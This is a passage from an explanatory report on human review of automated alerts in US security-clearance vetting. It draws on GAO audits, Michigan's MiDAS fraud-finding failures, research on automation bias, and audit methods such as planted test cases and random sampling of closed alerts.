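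The baseline is also unclear. Many agencies had few or no automated alerts before the reforms, so some officials were probably comparing alerts with the old reinvestigations.

The agencies that investigate alerts were more cautious. Of the 17 that answered a question about that work, 8 reported better information, 5 reported no change, 3 reported worse information, and 1 could not judge. Eleven said they were better able to mitigate risk. Of the 29 agencies that depend on an outside investigative agency to tell them about alerts, 11 found it at least somewhat challenging to get enough information. Contractors reported similar difficulty about as often.

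GAO surveyed 626 contractors, and 48 percent responded. An estimated 22 percent said the reforms had improved their ability to manage risk when hiring, 45 percent saw no change and 8 percent said it had worsened. The rest could not judge. Because the question was about hiring, the answers are weak evidence of how well alerts work.

The survey also raises doubts about enrollment numbers, which officials often cite as a sign of progress. About 53,700 workers in non-sensitive public trust positions were enrolled by March 2025, but DCSA's director confirmed to GAO that not all enrolled personnel were being continuously vetted. Workers can therefore be counted as enrolled before their checks begin. GAO does not say how many people were affected or why.

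GAO made no recommendations in this survey. GAO must repeat it every two years through 2029, which will show whether opinions change as more public trust workers join.

### How delays to the IT system affect alerts

In February 2026, GAO told a House subcommittee that DCSA still lacked a reliable schedule for the National Background Investigation Services, the system meant to replace its older vetting software. Auditors compared data from DCSA's scheduling tool with standard project management practices. They found that DCSA had not identified the chain of tasks that determines the finish date or calculated how likely it was to finish on time.

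The delays matter because continuous vetting still runs on the older systems while the number of alerts grows. GAO put the number needing review at about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 and more than 100,000 in April–June 2025. A third of the agencies it surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

The delays can also prolong the gaps in official data. One surveyed agency had spent months preparing for a new system to manage its adjudications before learning that DCSA would cancel it. The agency said it could not meet the new reporting requirements without such a system.

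GAO recommended that DCSA identify the critical chain of tasks and analyze the risks to its schedule. Program officials replied that a fixed chain of tasks would misrepresent their method of developing software in small steps. DCSA still aims to complete development by the end of fiscal 2027, but since April 2025 the council has postponed at least 46 percent of the milestones that depend on the system.

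### What inspectors general have found

Some inspectors general reached similar conclusions about official statistics before GAO did. In September 2021, the State Department's inspector general reported that the department had given ODNI inaccurate data on how long clearances took in fiscal 2019. In November 2023, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found that several of the seven organizations it reviewed did not accurately record or report their processing times, and that they calculated these times in different ways. ODNI and the Office of Personnel Management issued new guidance to fix this, but GAO later found that the guidance did not fully cover the basic steps for checking whether data are accurate and complete.

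These two audits dealt with the speed of the clearance process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general addressed continuous vetting more directly and found problems with how the commission enrolled its national security staff.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has examined what happens after a warning, both in the disputed September 2026 report on immigration employees and in a November audit of airport security badges. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reported that the Transportation Security Administration had failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them.

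The airport case is a useful comparison because the workers kept their access even though warnings existed, although airport badges differ from security clearances and involve a different vetting process. Among clearance holders, the average time to remove access after an alert is the figure most likely to reveal the same failure. Six of the seven agencies in GAO's audit did not report it.

The Air Force inspector general's report on Jack Teixeira's leak concerned supervisors who did not pass on what they knew, not reviewers who handled automated alerts.

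The Australian National Audit Office found a similar failure to share information in 2018. It reported that the government's central vetting agency was not telling departments what it knew about security risks posed by particular employees of theirs, although government policy required it to. Without that information, the departments could not watch for those risks.

### What the audits have not measured

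None of these audits measured the accuracy of the alerts or of reviewers' decisions about them. The table lists the main gaps and the evidence an auditor would need to fill them.

| Unanswered question | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| How many alerts name the wrong person or rest on a wrong record? | A random sample of alerts, checked against fingerprints, court files and lenders' records |
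| How many closed alerts should have stayed open? | A random sample of closed alerts, investigated again by people who don't know the first result |
| Would two reviewers make the same decision? | The same alerts, given separately to several analysts |
| How many serious problems produce no alert? | Full investigations of randomly chosen workers with no alerts |
| Do errors fall more heavily on some groups? | Error rates by race, sex and national origin |

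An audit of closed alerts would not need a huge sample. If auditors reinvestigated 1,000 alerts and found that reviewers had wrongly closed 10, they could be fairly confident that the true error rate was between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent. At 100,000 closures a quarter, that would mean roughly 500 to 1,800 mistakes. Getting the court files and interviewing people would be the expensive part.

GAO said in February 2026 that it was conducting two reviews of continuous vetting, one in the intelligence agencies and one across the executive branch, and expected to publish both in the fall. It described their scope but did not say whether they would test the accuracy of individual alerts.

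Auditors could study problems that the automated checks missed without ordering new investigations. For several years, some workers enrolled in these checks also went through periodic reinvestigations. If an investigator found a serious problem that had produced no alert, the worker's file should record the problem. Comparing those files with the alert records would give a first estimate of how much the software misses, at least for the kinds of problem that a reinvestigation can find.

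## What makes human review more than a formality?

Human review protects people only if the reviewer can find out that an alert is wrong and act on that finding. The reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the alert, time to examine it, the skill to interpret it and the authority to overrule the software. They also need to know that managers will not punish them for overruling it with good reason.

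In the invented case of Thomas Walker, the analyst who cleared him had all of these. She had time to get the Ohio court file, saw that it ruled Walker out, and could close the alert with her supervisor's agreement. Her skill would have been useless without the court file, because nothing in the database entry conflicted with Walker's details. If she had lacked the authority to close the alert, she would have passed it on despite knowing it was wrong.

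### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to compare benefit claims with the wages employers reported. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, determined whether the person had committed fraud and started collecting the money. Penalties could reach four times the overpayment. Staff took part in some of these decisions, so the state's later review allows a rare comparison between fully automated decisions and those that involved people.

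People often quote two error rates from this episode, 93 percent for the software alone and 44 percent with some human involvement. The first comes from an early, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December. The final figures appear in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Stage of the review | Who decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
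|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Software alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The interim figure comes from Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported it the same day as "about 44 percent", but the agency's own counts, 6,872 reversals in 14,454 cases, give 47.5 percent. The agency first put the number of cases with staff involvement at about 28,000, so it also seems to have reclassified some cases during the review. The best figures are therefore 85 and 44 percent.

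Most people whose cases were reversed still owed money. According to the Talent Investment Agency, they had received payments they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The state had wrongly accused them of fraud, and that accusation brought the heavy penalties.

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so those cases may have been stronger from the start. We therefore also cannot conclude that investigators halved the error rate.

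### Why Michigan's human step failed

Staff applied the same rules as the software. Judge David Lawson described these rules, called "logic trees," in a lawsuit that five claimants brought over the system (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, December 2020). The rules required a finding of fraud if a claimant did not answer the questionnaire within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. They required the same finding if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. An examiner who followed the logic trees had to reach the software's conclusion, whatever they thought of the case.

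Examiners also lacked independent evidence about wages. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the agency spread it evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $2,600 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other nine. Spread over 13 weeks, her pay becomes $200 a week, and she appears to have worked while claiming. An examiner who sees only the $200 will agree with the software. This averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in the interim review. In another 15 percent, the agency reversed its finding after it reached the claimant and learned something new.

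Some of the human involvement was clerical. One claimant, Hyon Pak, filled in his questionnaires by hand in 2012. Two years later, an employee typed his answers into MiDAS and opened the fraud cases, which the software closed about four hours later. In Kristen Mendyk's case, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions, but the system's log showed the software completing the final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

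Michelle Davison's case is more troubling because employees handled nearly every stage. The agency mailed her questionnaire to an address she had probably left. The post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. In December 2014 she gave the agency her new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. In January the agency issued another fraud finding, which she learned about when the government took her tax refund. She eventually appealed and won. The employees could have discovered the problem from the returned letter, but their rules allowed them to find fraud simply because she hadn't responded.

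CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had also given managers advice that would have discouraged leniency. It urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. CSG did recommend that an examiner review the software's decisions, but only an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would always have been easier. It is unclear whether the agency adopted this procedure.

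People inside the agency did notice a problem. Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded," according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The director switched off automated fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Individual reviewers could not fix a bad rule by correcting single cases, so the problem lasted until someone with power over the whole system acted.

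### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as the main protection against bad algorithms. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies then legitimize flawed systems, because having a reviewer reassures the public without fixing the algorithm. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame for mistakes to frontline staff.

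Time is part of the difficulty. Green told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

The Michigan lawsuit supports his point about blame. CSG and the software company FAST Enterprises argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases, so automated decisions had not injured them. Lawson rejected the argument because the logic trees had dictated the results either way. But the claimants still struggled to hold individuals responsible. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims because no earlier case had clearly established that such procedures were unlawful. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* reproduces the decision. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment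 Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reported that the state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people in a separate case. The state's own review had reversed roughly 44,000 fraud findings.

Green proposes a remedy he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

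A defender of human oversight can answer that people sometimes catch errors, and that requiring their involvement has value even when they often fail. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. A legal duty to investigate also gives outsiders a rule to enforce. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told Michigan that every fraud finding required "a complete investigation" and a chance for the claimant to respond. Without such a rule, federal officials would have had weaker grounds to object to decisions that software made overnight.

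The kind of judgment matters too. In one of Green's experiments, with Yiling Chen in 2019, participants used risk scores to make pretrial decisions about defendants, and they had no way to look up whether a defendant would commit a crime in the next year. An analyst validating an alert can check whether Walker lived in Ohio, so Green's pessimism applies less to validation than to an adjudicator's prediction about future debts.

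The defense works only where someone has shown that the reviewers catch errors, and Green wants agencies to prove this. DCSA could meet that demand by testing its analysts and reporting the results. His second demand, for public approval, is harder to meet in clearance vetting because the public cannot review thresholds that ODNI keeps secret. Congressional committees and inspectors general could examine the thresholds in private, but that would fall short of public approval.

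### Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists such steps among the known remedies for deference to automated suggestions, along with requiring reviewers to give written reasons whether they agree or disagree.

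The evidence is encouraging but mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier trials, reports that forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations when people made single decisions. It also describes a study of 373 participants making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, a task close to clearance work, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. The methods did worst with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

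A smaller experiment helps explain how an earlier judgment might protect people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered reasoning problems and rated their confidence before they saw an AI's prediction. The analysis covered 206 trials, from 27 people, in which the two answers differed. With each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of switching to the AI's answer fell 42 percent. For example, one more point would lower a 50 percent chance of switching to about 37 percent. The analysis was exploratory, and because everyone answered first, it cannot show that answering first improved the decisions. Confidence would also make people resist the AI's advice when it was correct.

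Users tend to dislike these methods. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the versions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. An agency with a growing queue would be tempted to drop the methods.

Vetting analysts already know about the alert when they open a file, but DCSA could still hide part of the software's output at first. It could show the analyst the court record and the worker's history and ask whether they describe the same person. The analyst would see the software's match result and risk rating only after answering.

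### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations have a poor record of reducing overreliance, and they can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem independently.

The type of explanation also matters. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's simulated parole decisions fairer. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations and explanations themselves to control the bias in each. They caution that the results may not apply to real AI systems, which might be more persuasive.

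In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring, AI suggestions made people more likely to choose wrong answers when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's written reasoning made this worse, while highlighting the relevant text made no significant difference. Expertise helped somewhat. When people saw only the AI's label, tutors deferred to wrong labels 66 percent of the time, compared with about 76 percent for participants recruited online.

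Explanations of alerts are useful to a vetting analyst when they are quick to check. An analyst can check "Debts of $27,000, overdue for 210 days" against two numbers in a credit report. With a paragraph about why the worker seems financially unreliable, the analyst has to take more on trust because there is nothing definite to verify.

Some evidence supports displaying the software's confidence. *First Impressions* (2026) cites one study in which a confidence score helped people adjust their trust to suit the model, and another in which a model's stated and observed accuracy both affected how much people trusted it. But better-adjusted trust does not guarantee better decisions, and the number has to be right. If matching software shows "95 percent" on 1,000 alerts, about 950 of them should name the right person. If only 700 do, analysts who trust the display will accept many of the 300 wrong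 matches. A score for how similar two names look is especially dangerous because analysts can easily mistake it for the chance that the match is correct.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when they have not seen the first reviewer's answer. Discussing the case together does not provide the same check. In a 2023 experiment on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues found that groups relied on an AI's recommendations more than individuals did, whether the recommendations were right or wrong, although groups were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation.

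It also matters which decisions get a second look. Suppose 100 alerts name the wrong person, and an analyst correctly closes 80 and wrongly upholds 20. If a manager reviews only the closures, as in CSG's proposal for examiners who disagreed with the software, the manager will never see the 20 mistakes and may undo some of the 80 correct decisions. If the manager reviews only the upheld alerts, serious cases that were wrongly closed will stay closed. In the Mirador pilot, supervisors reviewed every alert, so neither kind of mistake went unreviewed. But they did so after the analyst's initial decision, so they may not have judged the alerts independently.

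### Planted test cases

Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert an image of a weapon into a scan of an ordinary bag to test whether the screener notices. A vetting agency could test its reviewers in the same way with invented files, such as one that attributes a stranger's arrest to a fictional worker or one that lists a serious charge under a harmless-looking label.

Planted cases can train reviewers as well as measure their performance. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7 percent of them when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In 2007 they found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterward. Serious alerts are also rare, although reading a court file is very different from scanning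 a picture.

A modest number of planted cases gives only a rough score. An analyst who catches 45 of 50 scores 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 97 percent. It would make more sense to use planted cases to judge a whole office than to rank individual analysts. The cases also have to resemble real ones. If every planted arrest has the wrong middle name, analysts will learn to check middle names and little else. The agency must also keep invented records out of real workers' files.

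### Auditing closed alerts

Reinvestigating a random sample of closed alerts can reveal errors that nobody complained about, although it does not prevent the original mistakes. Michigan's review was a huge audit of this kind, but it covered people the agency had accused, not those it had cleared.

The most difficult question is how far to trust a clean result. Suppose auditors take 300 closed alerts at random, reinvestigate them and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be

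(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the auditors can rule out error rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones. The quarterly figures that Jamison reported imply roughly 460,000 low-risk alerts. If the Department of Homeland Security closed them all, a sample of 300 with no errors would still be consistent with up to 4,600 wrong closures.

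| Closed alerts sampled, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Possible errors in 460,000 closures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 460 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 46 |

Dividing three by the sample size, a shortcut known as the rule of three, gives nearly the same answers. At two hours each, 3,000 reinvestigations would take 6,000 hours, or three months' work for about 13 analysts. That is a small workload for an agency that handles hundreds of thousands of alerts.

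The table assumes that auditors catch every mistake in the cases they review. If they catch only half, the limit for a clean sample of 300 doubles to about 2 percent, or more than 9,000 closures. Auditors who read the same database entry as the first analyst could catch far fewer, so they need court files and other outside evidence as much as the analyst did.

### What overruling rates and appeals reveal

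The measure managers most often have is the overruling rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer rejects the software's output. A rate near zero is a reason to look more closely. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, Charette describes software that rated veterans' disabilities for the federal government. It significantly overestimated their benefits compared with what a human rater would have approved, yet staff overruled only 2 percent of 1.4 million ratings.

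Like a rate of agreement, an overruling rate cannot show whether reviewers made the right choices. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, sorts decisions into four types:

- following the AI when it is right
- following the AI when it is wrong
- overruling the AI when it is wrong
- overruling the AI when it is right

An overruling rate counts the last two types together. To separate them, the agency has to know which alerts were wrong, and it can learn that only from planted cases or an audit.

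Appeals can expose a badly broken system. By early 2016, Michigan's auditor general had found that only 8 percent of fraud findings survived an appeal, as Michigan Public (2016) reported. This warning came more than a year before the state finished its review. But only 4,955 of the fraud cases from that period, about 7 percent, were resolved by a judge or settlement on appeal, while 62,784 went unappealed. Many people never received notice of the finding, and claimants had only 30 days to contest it.

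A low reversal rate would be much less informative than Michigan's high one, because it could mean either that the decisions were sound or that people with good cases didn't know they could appeal. In clearance vetting, wrongly closed alerts also don't show up in appeals, because a worker whose serious problem goes unnoticed has no reason to object.

### How clearance vetting compares

Clearance vetting meets some of the conditions for meaningful review much better than Michigan did.

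| Condition | What helps | What is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | SEAD 6 makes agencies verify whose record it is, and staff can request court files | Outside evidence is slow to get, and some files are as sparse as the database entry |
| Time | Most alerts appear to be low-risk | 27,000 alerts were waiting for further investigation in June 2026 |
| Skill | Trained adjudicators apply detailed written guidelines | No published test shows how often analysts catch a wrong alert |
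| Authority to overrule | Analysts can reject an alert, and adjudicators can clear the worker | Closing one alert does not correct the source record or a bad threshold |
| No penalty for overruling | Written reasons and a supervisor's agreement can protect an analyst | A missed threat is likely to bring far more blame than a wrongly upheld alert |

The clearest improvement over Michigan's system is the authority reviewers have. SEAD 4 lets adjudicators weigh the circumstances, so Karen Lewis's medical bills could change the result. In Michigan, logic trees dictated the examiner's conclusion, so the bills would have made no difference to an examiner who had to find fraud because a form was late.

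DCSA's treatment of people who don't respond is closer to Michigan's. It can withdraw a worker's eligibility over a late questionnaire, and it has trouble reaching some of the people its alerts concern. An employee who has moved, as Michelle Davison had, could lose access without anyone deciding whether the original alert was right. DCSA could require staff to confirm that the worker received the request before they act on a missing response, and to try a second method of contact if they can't.

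Time is the weakest condition and affects most of the others, because hurried analysts are likely to skip outside evidence first. DCSA could let analysts pause the clock on an alert while they wait for that evidence, so that careful work does not count against them in the agency's average times.

### Scores and summaries

Reviewers need independent evidence just as much when an AI system scores or summarizes people, but it is harder to get. A threshold alert points to a record that the reviewer can open, whereas a summary tends to replace the record. If the tool leaves out Lewis's repayment agreement, the adjudicator has no reason to look for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. A citation helps only if the reviewer opens the document, and even then it will not lead to a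 fact that the summary omitted. An agency could reduce this risk by having reviewers read the worker's own explanation before the AI's account of it.

Reviewers also need to know how a particular tool fails. In 2026 Michigan was using AI to help process applications for food aid. In the Daily Press article *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), a law professor named Gilman said that reviewers must understand such systems' limits to avoid deferring to them too much. An analyst can learn the limits of a debt rule from one sentence, but someone has to test a language model on many files and tell analysts which facts it tends to miss.

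Planted cases, random audits and protection for people who overrule the software would all work with scores and summaries, but they would need repeating more often. A fixed rule gives the same answer until someone rewrites it, so last year's test still applies, whereas a new version of an AI model can make different mistakes that analysts who learned to catch the old ones may miss.

Other advantages depend on fixed, readable rules, which an analyst can easily check and an auditor can reapply with the same result. When a rule is bad, investigators can find every case it affected. Michigan traced 72 percent of its interim reversals to one way of averaging wages. If the state had used a risk score that combined hundreds of facts, it might have learned that the score was often wrong but not been able to identify a single cause or the other people harmed.

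Agencies are still extending the rule-based approach. According to the *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, DCSA updated eVetting in early 2026 to apply new rules to moderate-risk public trust cases. Readable rules make such a system easier to audit, but that helps only if someone audits it. Michigan's rules were also readable, yet the agency enforced them for nearly two years.
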